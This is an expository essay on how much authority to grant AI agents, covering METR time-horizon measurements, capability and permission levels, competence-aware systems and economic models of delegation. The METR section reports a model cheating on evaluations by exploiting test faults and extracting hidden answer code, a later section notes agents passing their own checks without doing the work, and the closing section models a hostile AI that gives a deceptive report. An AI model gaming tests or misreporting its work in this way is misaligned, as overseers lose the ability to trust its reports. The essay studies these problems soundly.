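METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes a measure that makes the required reliability explicit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure, called *time horizon*, which is the length of task that a model completes with a given probability. Task length is the time a human expert needs, and it serves as a proxy for difficulty.

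To estimate it, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. With t for the human time and h for the 50 percent horizon, the curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80 percent horizon is the value of t at which the curve passes through 0.8.

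For Claude Mythos Preview, a model that METR added to its chart in May 2026, the 50 percent horizon is at least 16 hours. The 80 percent horizon is about 4 hours, according to Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Taking 16 hours as exact makes β equal to 1, and the curve then gives horizons for stricter requirements:

| Required reliability | Longest task, in human time |
| --- | --- |
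| 50 percent | 16 hours |
| 80 percent | 4 hours |
| 95 percent | about 51 minutes |
| 99 percent | about 10 minutes |

The figures for 95 and 99 percent are extrapolations, and they would be even lower if the 50 percent horizon were above 16 hours and the 80 percent horizon unchanged. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon, because measuring one would take many more short tasks and a few faulty tasks could distort it. Still, the horizon clearly shortens as the required reliability rises, so a company that can accept failure half the time would give the same model very different work than one that can accept it only once in a hundred tries.

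A model's reliability can also vary widely between tasks of the same length as its 50 percent horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* illustrates this with GPT-5, whose 50 percent horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. (Its 80 percent horizon was 25 minutes, according to METR's evaluation as reported by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*.) On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A principal who could tell these groups apart in advance could safely delegate the first and keep the second. Human time alone doesn't separate them, so it is too coarse to define a class of decision.

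### What METR warns about

METR warns that measurements on its chart above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it had when it added Mythos Preview, so the 50 percent figure for that model is at the edge of what the method can measure. It also warns that a time horizon is not the time an agent can work unattended. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained and precisely specified, and a program can score the result. The human times are for a capable person who is new to the project, such as a freelancer. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

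The scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty for AI was nearly flat across tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

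METR's (2026) June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol revealed a more basic problem. The model often raised its score by exploiting faults in the test environment or using forbidden methods. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, and its horizon estimate depended heavily on how it treated those attempts. The model looks more competent if correct answers count regardless of how it got them. But a principal who delegates a decision usually wants it made within the rules, and an agent that gets the right result by a forbidden method hasn't decided well in that sense.

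METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, in an update titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding.

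Results from ordinary work support the same conclusion. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13 percent. The agents were improving quickly, but they still completed fewer than half of these tasks, which are much shorter than 16 hours. Naam estimates that the 80 percent horizon for real tasks was about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for impossible tasks and faulty tools. He concludes that charts like METR's badly mislead people about current capabilities.

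Part of the gap comes from the units, as he acknowledges. An expert may finish in one hour what takes a generally skilled programmer up to ten, so an hour of work at OpenAI may be harder than an hour on METR's scale. The models and tasks also differ. Even so, a company cannot infer from a benchmark how competent an agent is at the company's own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on actual tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two models at the top of its own index.

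### High or low competence, wide or narrow authority

An agent's competence doesn't determine its authority. Suppose one purchasing agent chooses well in 98 of 100 orders and another in 80. Each may have wide authority, which lets it order alone, or narrow authority, which requires a manager to approve every order, so there are four possible combinations. If the manager catches nine in ten bad orders and never stops a good one, the weaker agent with narrow authority will average two bad purchases per 100 proposed orders, the same as the stronger agent with wide authority.

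| | Wide authority | Narrow authority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High competence | 2 bad orders, no reviews | 0.2 bad orders, 100 reviews |
| Low competence | 20 bad orders, no reviews | 2 bad orders, 100 reviews |

Most companies hope for a competent agent with wide authority. The main danger is that conditions change without anyone noticing. If fraudsters start to imitate approved suppliers, the 98 percent figure no longer applies, and nobody is reviewing the orders.

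When the competent agent has narrow authority, the manager reviews 100 orders to stop about two bad ones. That looks wasteful for bolts, but NASA made a similar choice with its early Mars rovers because a failure would have been very expensive. Reviewing every order also makes sense during a trial period, since the company can't know that the agent is right 98 percent of the time until someone has checked.

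Low competence combined with wide authority produces 20 bad orders. Few companies would choose this combination deliberately, but they can end up with it by testing an agent on reorders and, because it did well, letting it choose new suppliers, which is a different class of decision.

When an agent has low competence and narrow authority, two bad orders go out, the same number as when the competent agent works alone. But here the reliability depends mostly on the manager's review. If she starts to skim and catches only half of the bad orders, ten go out.

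The company can also redraw the classes of orders. Suppose the weaker agent makes nearly all its mistakes with new suppliers and gets 99 percent of reorders right. The company could let it place reorders alone and require approval for everything else. The weaker agent would then have more freedom over reorders than a stronger agent whose every order needs approval, and the company would have good reason for the difference.

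### Capability levels and allowed levels at ExxonMobil

Companies that deploy many agents want a simpler procedure than measuring each agent on every class of decision. *Separating Capability from Permission*, which Haining Zheng and colleagues at ExxonMobil published in July 2026, proposes one that rates what an agent can do from C1 to C5 and what it is allowed to do from A1 to A5.

| Level | Capability (C) | Allowed autonomy (A) |
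| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Recognises patterns and returns a result when called | Performs a bounded task when a human calls it |
| 2 | Reasons well enough to help people decide | Advises, while humans carry out every action |
| 3 | Plans and uses tools to complete a task that humans define | Acts under supervision |
| 4 | Plans and completes open-ended work from a goal | Pursues a human goal within fixed constraints, without approval for each step |
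| 5 | Runs a whole operation, monitoring and adapting | Decides within policies that humans set beforehand |

At A3, each action must be approved, be reversible, or come with some means of limiting the damage. At A4, humans no longer watch the steps, so failures tend to come from badly specified goals. The allowed levels resemble the user roles described earlier, but those roles come with no procedure for choosing between them.

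Zheng and colleagues start by rating the agent's capability, which sets the highest level it may have. An agent at C3, for example, can have A3 at most. Reviewers then ask whether the risk at a given level is acceptable, considering the possible impact, whether actions can be reversed, who is accountable and what safeguards exist. If the risk is too high, they consider a lower level. If it is unacceptable even at A1, the company must redesign the application before deploying it. The highest level an agent can get is therefore

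A = max {a ≤ C : the risk at level a is acceptable}

One of the two cases is a data engineering system that finds and repairs gaps in sensor data from drilling. A supervising agent receives a request such as "find and fix data gaps" and divides the work among specialised agents. One detects the gaps, another examines the logs to find out why they occurred, and another starts a *backfill* job that loads the missing data. Each specialised agent has a rating of only C3, but together they can break a goal into steps and carry them out, so the whole system has a rating of C4. Rating the system as a whole is sensible, since a reviewer who rated only the parts would underestimate what it can do.

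ExxonMobil runs the system at A3. An unsupervised backfill job can corrupt other systems that use the data, lower the data's quality without anyone noticing, or waste computing power. A human therefore monitors the results, approves consequential actions and can reverse them. The conditions are otherwise favourable, because people can check the repaired data against a reliable record and each specialised agent reasons in only three or four steps. Zheng and colleagues also describe the repairs as reversible, but somebody must first notice that a repair was wrong, which is difficult if the damage isn't visible.

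They would also accept A2, at which the system would recommend repairs and people would make them. The company could start there and move to A3 once it had better ways to undo repairs, without rating the system's capability again. They rule out A4 however capable the system is, because the company isn't prepared to delegate that much authority over data it depends on for production.

Their other case is an assistant for engineers in oil and gas fields, who have about 20,000 free-text reports to review each year. The assistant rates C3 but may only advise, because nobody can check its conclusions against an independent record and an engineer can't easily replace equipment of the wrong size once it is down a well. In both cases, the permitted level depends at least as much on whether people can detect and repair mistakes as on how competent the system is.

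### Should capability cap permission?

The capability levels, C1 to C5, describe kinds of ability, such as planning and using several tools, but they don't measure competence because they don't include a success rate. An agent that completes 60 percent of open-ended tasks and one that completes 99 percent could both be C4, and both could then be eligible for A4, though the difference may show up in the risk review.

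This matters most for the rule that a system's allowed level cannot exceed its capability level. Zheng and colleagues remark that a less capable system may get greater freedom "within a tightly constrained scope". One can read this as consistent with the rule, because a C3 system at A3 has more freedom than a C4 system at A2, yet neither exceeds its capability level.

But the reason they give, a tight scope, also supports exceptions. A program that reorders printer paper whenever stock falls below ten boxes can't plan and hardly reasons, so it would be C1, and the rule would allow it to run only when somebody calls it. Yet an office could sensibly let it run unattended for years, buying one product from one supplier under a monthly cap. Humans would set the policy beforehand and not supervise the steps, as at A5, but on a tiny scale.

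The conflict arises because each allowed level combines the scope of the work with the amount of supervision. A5 means little supervision across a whole organisation, so there is no level for little supervision of a single trivial task. If the two are separated, capability limits scope, because there is no point in giving an open-ended goal to a program that can't plan. How much supervision a program needs depends on how reliably it makes the decisions within its scope and how serious its mistakes would be. The paper program may make those decisions better than a sophisticated agent that sometimes misreads the stock figures.

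The ceiling is easier to defend as a safeguard for reviewers. Zheng and colleagues designed the framework for lawyers and risk specialists as well as engineers, and they expect most applications to stay between A1 and A3. A rule that occasionally restricts a harmless program may be worth having if it stops a department from giving an ambitious goal to a weak agent. But a company that adopts the rule should treat it as a presumption and allow exceptions for narrow tasks with a good record.

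### Competence-aware systems

People rate the capability of ExxonMobil's agents before deployment. In *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020) doubt that designers can determine competence that early, because designers can't anticipate every situation and initial tests may overstate a system's competence. A *competence-aware system* learns from a human supervisor's reactions how much autonomy to use for each action in each situation.

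The system combines three models. The *domain model* describes the task as a set of states S and a set of actions A. It gives the probability T(s, a, s′) that action a leads from state s to state s′, and the cost C(s, a) of taking action a in state s. The aim is to reach a goal state at the lowest expected cost.

The *autonomy model* contains a set of levels L. Basich and colleagues use four:

| Level | What the human does | Feedback the system can receive |
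| --- | --- | --- |
| 0: no autonomy | Performs the action | None |
| 1: verified | Approves or refuses beforehand | Approval or disapproval |
| 2: supervised | Watches and can take over | An override, or no signal |
| 3: unsupervised | Nothing | None |

A function κ, the *autonomy profile*, gives the set of levels allowed for each state and action:

κ(s, a) ⊆ L

A car might be allowed all four levels for changing lanes on an empty motorway, but only levels 0 and 1 for passing a group of pedestrians. The profile grants authority in fine detail and can express legal, ethical or technical limits, or temporary caution. The autonomy model also includes a cost μ for operating at each level.

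The *human feedback model* has four parts: the possible signals, the probability λ of each signal, the cost ρ to the human, and a function τ describing what happens after the human takes control. Both λ and τ are unknown at the start, and the system estimates them from experience.

The planning problem is to choose both an action and a level in every state so that the expected total cost is as low as possible, including the human's effort. The plan may never use a level outside κ. The level affects what happens next. At level 1, the probability of reaching s′ is

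λ(approval) · T(s, a, s′) + λ(disapproval) · [s′ = s]

where the bracket equals 1 if the state stays the same and 0 otherwise. A refusal leaves the system where it was. At level 2, the probability is

λ(no signal) · T(s, a, s′) + λ(override) · τ(s, a, s′)

because the human determines the outcome after taking over.

Basich and colleagues then define the system's competence χ for an action as the least costly level, given how the human would really respond:

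χ(s, a) = argmin over l in L of q(s, (a, l); λᴴ)

Here λᴴ is the human's true pattern of feedback, and q is the expected total cost of taking action a at level l and planning as well as possible afterwards. (Strictly, the state also records the level used in the previous step.) They expect the answer will usually be the highest level the human allows, but it can be lower if the human interrupts so often at the higher level that asking first would have a lower expected cost.

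A system is *level-optimal* if it operates at its competence in every state. If it does so in 90 percent of states, it is 90 percent level-optimal.

### A robot and a door

Suppose a delivery robot reaches a closed door. Opening the door costs the robot 1 unit. If a human opens it, the cost is 10. A request for approval costs 4, and having a human watch costs 2. If the human refuses a request or takes over, the human opens the door. With p for the chance of approval and o for the chance of an override, the expected costs are:

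| Level | Expected cost |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 4 + p + 10(1 − p) = 14 − 9p |
| 2 | 2 + (1 − o) + 10o = 3 + 9o |
| 3 | 1 |

At first the robot may use only levels 0 and 1 for doors. It has no data on the human, so it starts with p = 0.5. The expected cost of asking is then 9.5, slightly less than that of handing over, so the robot asks. The human approves, and the robot opens the door and records the signal. After many approvals, its estimate of p reaches 0.95 and the expected cost of asking falls to 5.45.

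Level 2 now has a lower estimated cost, but the profile does not allow it. A learning system would normally try new options at random, which is dangerous here. Basich and colleagues instead use *gated exploration*, in which the robot must get a human's permission before it tries a forbidden level. If the human agrees, the robot adds level 2 to the profile for this action and opens the door under supervision. If nobody intervenes over many trips, the estimated cost approaches 3, and the robot may request level 3.

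At another door the human refuses every time, because the door opens towards the robot and the robot can't pull. The estimate of p falls towards 0 and the cost of asking approaches 14, so the robot learns to hand this door over without asking. In both cases the human eventually answers fewer questions.

Basich and colleagues prove that such a system eventually becomes level-optimal if it keeps encountering every combination of state and action and if the human's feedback is consistent and settles into a stable pattern. The human must also be willing to allow the best level and every level on the way to it. A human who would accept level 3 but never level 2 could leave the system stuck at level 1.

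### What the experiments found

Basich and colleagues tested the system in a simulation where a delivery robot had to cross a campus with crosswalks and coloured doors. The colours had different meanings in different buildings, and the robot could learn them only from feedback. After 150 trips on one fixed route and about 275 feedback signals, it reached almost 100 percent level-optimality in the states it could still encounter. Across all states the figure stayed near 90 percent, because the robot no longer visited many of them.

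The share of actions at each level changed as follows:

| Level | First trip | After 25 trips | After 100 trips | After 150 trips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0: no autonomy | 12.5% | 25.0% | 18.2% | 12.5% |
| 1: verified | 45.8% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 2: supervised | 0% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3: unsupervised | 41.7% | 12.5% | 81.8% | 87.5% |

By the end, the robot either acted alone or handed over control. Level 2 was useful only for learning, though Basich and colleagues attribute this to the costs in the example and don't expect it in every case.

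When the start and destination changed on every trip, the robot took longer but learned more widely. It was about 95 percent level-optimal across all states after 150 trips and close to 100 percent after 450, with about 375 signals.

In the other simulation, a car had to pass an obstacle by driving into the oncoming lane. It could ask for approval before entering the lane, but once there it couldn't safely stop and wait for an answer, so it relied on a human to take over. The car reached almost 90 percent level-optimality with fewer than 60 signals, and its final plan used only unsupervised actions. That is a small number of signals for a person to supply, but the simulation didn't involve real supervisors, who get tired or change their minds.

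A system can also be highly level-optimal without being able to do much. A robot that correctly hands every door over to a human is 100 percent level-optimal. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) addresses this problem. If a robot can't distinguish push doors from pull doors, a human who sensibly approves one kind and refuses the other will seem to answer at random, so the robot has to keep asking or handing over.

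Their improved system looks for situations in which human feedback seems random, then searches its unused sensor data for a feature that predicts it. In the tests, the human's answers depended on visibility at crosswalks and on the size and mechanism of doors, none of which the robot initially considered. The researchers also included misleading features, such as door colours that matched door sizes in one building. On random routes, the improved robot found the right features and reached nearly 100 percent level-optimality. On a fixed route, the standard robot stayed below 40 percent in the states it had visited, more than 40 points behind the improved one. But the improved robot never learned on that route that visibility mattered, because it used only one crosswalk and had nothing to compare it with.

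### When the human is wrong

Suppose the robot reaches a crosswalk at a blind corner, where its cameras can't detect approaching cars in time. One supervisor knows this and always refuses to let it cross. Another believes the robot can see round the corner, so she always approves, never takes over and is willing to let it cross alone. With costs like those in the door example, the robot's competence at this crosswalk is level 0 under the cautious supervisor and level 3 under the trusting one, even though its cameras and the chance of a collision are the same in both cases.

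Basich and colleagues accept this consequence. Their definition applies to the human and the machine together, and they state that the system "is only as competent as the human authority believes it to be". They give the example of a human who lowers the system's competence by underestimating it. Under the same definition, overestimating the system raises its competence, which is more dangerous.

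In such cases χ represents the most efficient way for one machine and one supervisor to share an action, given what that supervisor believes. This helps reduce unnecessary questions. But χ doesn't measure competence in the sense of deciding well, and a principal can't use it as evidence that a grant is justified, because it already depends on the supervisor's willingness to approve.

The learning process is also unlikely to correct the mistake. The robot updates its predictions of the human but not its model of whether its own actions succeed, so a near miss doesn't by itself make crossing look like a worse choice. Gated exploration doesn't help because the same trusting supervisor controls the gate. Once the robot reaches level 3, it gets no more feedback about the crossing. Only an accident or an outside complaint would lead someone to change the profile.

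*Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* assumes that the human understands the system well enough to stop actions it can't perform, but acknowledges that this may not hold in practice. Its proposed remedies include training supervisors, setting standard criteria for feedback, and giving supervisors a way to signal uncertainty. The signal would help only when a supervisor recognizes that she is uncertain.

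The problem is worse for office software, where users often approve familiar prompts without reading them. A competence-aware purchasing agent with a careless manager would learn that approval is almost certain and soon ask to order alone. The company could prevent this by recording the results of each order, such as returns, late deliveries and overcharges, and expanding the agent's authority only if those results were good.

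### Whether a system can judge its own competence

Records of an agent's performance accumulate slowly, so it would help if the agent could tell when it was likely to fail. The escalation rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* depends on this ability, because an agent must estimate its chance of success before deciding whether to ask.

A useful estimate has to separate good decisions from bad ones as well as be accurate on average. Suppose an agent makes 90 good choices in 100 orders and gives every order a 90 percent chance of success. Its estimates are perfectly accurate on average but useless for escalation, because any threshold sends the manager either all of the orders or none. Another agent with the same record gives 99 percent for 85 of its good choices, and 95 percent for the other 5 good ones and all 10 bad ones. It is overconfident, since two-thirds of the orders it rates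 at 95 percent are bad, but a threshold of 97 percent would send the manager just those 15 orders, including every bad one. A company can correct for steady overconfidence like this by moving the threshold.

Indirect evidence from 2026 gives reason for caution. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's agents often need close supervision because work that appears finished can contain mistakes requiring substantial correction. An agent that presents such work as complete has either misjudged it or not checked it. The article doesn't establish how often this happens, or whether the agents would have expressed doubt if asked.

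The cheating that METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol raises a different problem. An agent that checks its work by running tests may conclude that it has succeeded when it has only found a way to pass them. METR notes that prompt wording can influence how often a model cheats, so the rate isn't a fixed property of the model. But self-assessment is still a weak basis for authority if an agent can pass its own checks without doing the work.

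Newsroom America's account of METR's tests suggests that self-assessment may be hardest where automatic checks are missing. Models that are worse than people at scoring arguments may also be poor judges of their own arguments. This is an inference, since judging someone else's argument is a different skill from predicting one's own success.

None of these findings shows whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results, which a company would need to check before relying on it. The company could have the purchasing agent state a probability of success for each of 500 orders, then compare those probabilities with the outcomes. It would have to do this separately for reorders and first-time purchases, because an agent's confidence may be accurate for one class and not the other.

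Until the company has such a comparison, it can let low reported confidence narrow the agent's authority without letting high confidence widen it. If the agent reports a 60 percent chance that an offer is sound, the manager reviews the order even when it is within the agent's 5,000-dollar limit and might be fine. She also reviews any order above that limit, even if the agent reports 99 percent.

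## How much authority to grant

A company that knows how reliably its purchasing agent works still has to decide how much freedom to give it. Economists have studied this kind of problem since 1977, when Bengt Holmström analysed a principal who depends on an agent with slightly different goals. The agent knows facts that determine the right choice, but the principal can't observe them. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) analyses a version in which she also can't promise payments that depend on what the agent does. She can, however, choose the *delegation set*, the actions from which the agent may pick on its own for a given decision.

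An agent's *bias* is the gap between what it prefers and what the principal prefers. A human manager may be biased because he likes running a large department. An AI agent has no such interests, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), but its choices can still diverge from the principal's. It pursues its objective as written, so an agent told to resolve customers' complaints quickly may close them without solving anything. An agent may also rely on a vendor's web page that the principal never sees and would not have trusted. A purchasing agent whose instructions penalise shortages more than surpluses will order too much, and economists would call that a bias whatever its cause.

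### A limit on the size of an order

Suppose the agent orders bolts once a month. The number the company needs, t, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 (in thousands), and only the agent knows it. If the agent orders a, the company loses (a − t)², so doubling the error quadruples the loss. The agent prefers to order t + b, where b is its bias. If b is 0.2, it would order 500 bolts when the company needs 300.

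If the company doesn't delegate, it does best to order 0.5 every month. Its expected loss is then the variance of t, which is 1/12, or about 0.083. If it gives the agent full discretion, the order is always too large by b, and the loss is b² = 0.040.

The company can also set an upper limit c. The agent then orders t + b as long as that is within the limit, and orders c otherwise. The expected loss is

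L(c) = b²(c − b) + ∫ from c−b to 1 of (c − t)² dt = b²(c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³]/3

The derivative with respect to c is b² − (1 − c)². It is negative when c is below 1 − b and positive between there and 1, so the best limit is

c = 1 − b

With this limit, the expected loss is b² − 4b³/3. For b = 0.2, the limit is 800 bolts and the loss is 0.029, lower than under full discretion or no delegation.

The formula applies only when b is below one half. An agent with a larger bias would want at least 500 bolts even when the company needs none, so it would order the maximum every month. The company might as well fix the order at 500 itself.

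### Why the limit beats both extremes

When the company needs fewer than 600 bolts, the limit makes no difference, and the agent orders 200 too many. When the need is higher, the agent orders 800. An order of 800 therefore tells the company only that it needs between 600 and 1,000 bolts, and 800 is what it would have chosen with just that information. Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, give the general condition. If θ̂ is the level of need at which the limit starts to bind, the best limit satisfies

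θ̂ + b = E[θ | θ ≥ θ̂]

where the right-hand side is the average need among all cases at or above θ̂. Here θ̂ is 0.6 and both sides equal 0.8.

The limit lets the company use the agent's knowledge in 60 percent of months, which a fixed order does not. In the other 40 percent, it reduces the average loss from 0.040 under full discretion to 0.013. It does no worse than full discretion in any month, because when the company needs 1,000 bolts, an order of 800 misses by 200, the same as the 1,200 the agent would otherwise order.

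That last advantage disappears if the warehouse holds only 1,000 bolts. Full discretion then results in a loss of 0.035, since the agent can't overshoot as far. In the months of greatest need, the company would be better off without the limit, but the limit is still better on average.

A minimum order would not help, because this agent never orders too few. Holmström proved that in this setting no other delegation set does better than a single unbroken range. Melumad and Shibano (1991) let the bias change in proportion to the need and found that a single range remains best unless the bias is very sensitive to the need, in which case the company should offer just two order sizes. Alonso and Matouschek extended the analysis to other kinds of bias and found that a single range is best when the two parties' preferences are sufficiently aligned.

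*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) applies this kind of limit to AI, where it can represent a cap on spending, tool use or authorisation. In one example, the AI has a bias of 0.25 and a cap of 0.7. It takes its preferred action until the right action reaches 0.45, then stays at 0.7.

### Closer preferences earn more discretion

The best limit rises as the bias falls:

| Bias | Loss with full discretion | Best limit | Loss with that limit |
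| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.8 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.7 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.160 | 0.6 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.5 | 0.083 |

An agent with a bias of 0.1 can respond to changes in need over most of the range, and the limit hardly matters. With a bias of 0.4, the agent always orders between 400 bolts and the limit of 600, so the company gains little over fixing the order at 500.

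The row for 0.3 is the most useful in practice. Full discretion is worse there than no delegation, so a company that considered only those two options would keep the decision. Delegating with a limit of 700 bolts cuts the loss by about a third. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI support for managers' decisions, cites Wouter Dessein's result that delegation is efficient only when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's. How close they must be depends on the tools the principal has. In the bolt example, full discretion beats a fixed order up to a bias of about 0.29, and a well-chosen limit does so up to 0.5.

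### Bias and error together

So far the agent has known exactly how many bolts the company needs. Suppose instead that it misjudges the need by an independent error that averages zero and has variance s². With full discretion, the expected loss is

b² + s²

If the error s is 0.25 and the bias b is 0.2, the loss is about 0.10, which is worse than the 0.083 from not delegating. Either fault alone would have been acceptable, since the bias adds 0.040 to the loss and the error adds 0.0625. A company that assessed competence and alignment separately, and passed the agent on both, could therefore end up worse off than if it had made the decision itself.

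A limit can make delegation worthwhile again. Suppose the agent's estimate is 250 bolts too high or 250 too low, equally often. The best limit then satisfies (1 − c)² = b² + s², which gives about 680 bolts, and the expected loss falls to 0.050. The stricter limit helps because it stops the agent from acting on its largest overestimates. It can't do that if the error arises after the agent has chosen, for example if the agent garbles the order it sends to the supplier. The loss under the best limit is then 0.092, and the company should set the order quantity itself instead of delegating.

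### Choosing between a human and an AI

The company might also employ a human buyer who could make the decision. Under the theory so far, the AI should decide if its choices are closer to what the company wants. But Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) argue in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* that a human has to make an effort to learn what each option is worth, and the company may have to motivate that effort. When the company wants the effort, it is more likely to give the human authority.

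In the purchasing example, a buyer who will choose the supplier has a reason to visit factories and check references. If the AI will choose regardless of what she finds, she has less reason to bother, and the company loses information that might have been useful even to the AI.

Athey and colleagues also find that a company that wants human effort will invest less in making its AI reliable and may adopt a biased one. A buyer who expects the AI to be right nearly every time has little to gain from working out the answer herself. The finding depends on the human's effort being worth having, so it gives no reason to keep the buyer in charge of routine reorders, where she knows nothing that the AI doesn't.

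Ball and Gao study how a principal can use the delegation set to motivate effort. Their agent starts out uninformed and can exert effort for a chance of learning the right action. They find that the best set may have a gap around the decision the agent would make if it learned nothing. With b = 0.2, an uninformed buyer would like to order 700 bolts. If the company forbids orders between 600 and 800, staying uninformed is worse for him, so he has more reason to do research.

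They also find an exception to the rule that less bias is better. For some costs of research, the principal prefers an agent with a small bias to one with none, because the gap then penalises an uninformed agent while harming the principal less. Whether this works with an AI agent depends on how it was trained and instructed. If a program searches the same three databases every time, forbidding the order it would usually choose will not make it search harder.

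### When the company does not know the bias

The worked example assumes that the company knows the agent's bias but can't correct it. If the agent ordered 200 bolts too many every month, the company could subtract 200 from each order and lose nothing. Economists rule this out because a human agent would notice and ask for 200 more. With an AI agent that doesn't react to corrections, subtracting is better than any limit, but a company rarely knows the bias precisely enough to do this. The limit is useful only if the company keeps its promise not to interfere with orders below it. Alonso and Matouschek (2004), in *Relational Delegation*, examine a principal who has to sustain such an arrangement over many rounds, and find that a threshold is still optimal for small biases.

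A limit doesn't require such precision. Suppose the bias is either 0.1 or 0.3, with equal probability. The best single limit then satisfies

(1 − c)² = E[b²]

which gives 776 bolts, slightly fewer than the 800 that suit a known bias of 0.2. The expected loss is 0.033, compared with 0.031 if the company could find out the bias and adjust the limit. Not knowing the direction is no worse in this example. If the agent may order either 200 too many or 200 too few, a minimum of 200 and a maximum of 800 keep the loss at 0.029 in both cases.

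The company also has to know how likely each level of need is. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) considers a principal who doesn't know this. The best random rule always allows one default action. The agent may ask for more discretion, and a lottery determines whether it can choose from a range of other actions. The ends of the range are also random, and the lower end is some distance above the default, so the agent can't use its discretion to add only a few bolts to the standard order. Few companies would want to justify a lottery to an auditor, but the rule still uses bounded discretion.

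The company does more harm by being confidently wrong about the bias than by acknowledging that it is uncertain. If it believes that the bias is 0.05, it will allow orders of up to 950 bolts. If the true bias is 0.2, this leads to a small loss of 0.033. If the true bias is 0.4, the loss is 0.109, and the company would have done better not to delegate.

People tend to mispredict what an AI system would choose on their behalf. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) asked 300 people in the United States to make choices about risk, delayed payments, sharing money and strategic games, and then to predict what OpenAI's GPT-4o would choose for a user. Accurate predictions earned a bonus. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what the model chose. Individuals also tended to expect the model to share their own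 preferences, and those with more experience of AI predicted no better. GPT-4o is now an old model, and the researchers accept that newer ones may behave more as people expect. They think the tendency to project one's own preferences will last longer, since it doesn't depend on what the model does.

They also show that a better-aligned AI can leave such users worse off. Suppose a user notices only half of an AI's bias. If losses grow with the square of the bias, she perceives only a quarter of the cost. Research is too expensive for her, and acting on her own without it costs her 100 dollars. An AI with a true cost of 440 dollars seems to cost 110, so she declines to use it. If better alignment lowers the true cost to 360 dollars, the apparent cost falls to 90, so she delegates and loses 260 dollars more than she would have by acting alone.

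### Delegating some decisions and not others

In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) consider it unrealistic to assume that an AI's bias is known. They weigh an agent's alignment against its accuracy and its *reach* (the options and situations it has access to), and they allow the principal to be uncertain about all three.

In one of their examples, Alice decides whether to open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. On her own, she always opens it and gets 2 on average. Bob can rule out one of the wrong numbers before choosing, but he values every outcome either 4 higher or 3 lower than she does, and she doesn't know which. If he shared her preferences, letting him decide would raise her average to 2.33. With the unknown bias, her average would be about 1.92, so she should decide for herself.

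Such a result can reverse when the agent has more options. If Bob could open boxes that Alice can't, and all of them contained more than her best box, she should delegate even if he tried to choose the worst for her. Having more options can also be a reason not to delegate to him, since some of them may be much worse.

Herrmann and colleagues prove that a principal willing to delegate every possible decision to an agent would have to agree with its preferences between any two actions once she learned what it believes and values. It is not enough for the agent to decide well on average. They conclude that universal delegation requires near-perfect alignment, whereas delegating particular kinds of decision can make sense even with considerable misalignment. Their proof assumes that both parties maximise expected utility, which real AI systems may not do. Still, it supports granting authority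 separately for each class of decision, because a bias that rules out unlimited authority may be harmless in monthly orders for bolts.

### When the AI might be hostile

Whereas a bias of 0.2 is a mild disagreement, Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, consider an AI that may be trying either to help or to do as much harm as possible. The AI advises on a risky treatment. The system's designer gains 1 for treating a patient who needs it and loses 1 for treating one who doesn't. The designer knows that 40 percent of patients need the treatment, and gives the AI a patient attribute that divides the patients into groups of 40 and 60 percent.

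In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, the AI reports this, and the payoff is 0.4 per patient. In the worst case, the groups are unchanged, but the AI reports that two-thirds of the larger group need treatment. Since two-thirds of 60 percent is 40 percent, the report fits the designer's knowledge that 40 percent of patients need treatment. The designer then treats the whole larger group, none of whom need it, and the payoff is −0.6 per patient, compared with 0 for treating nobody.

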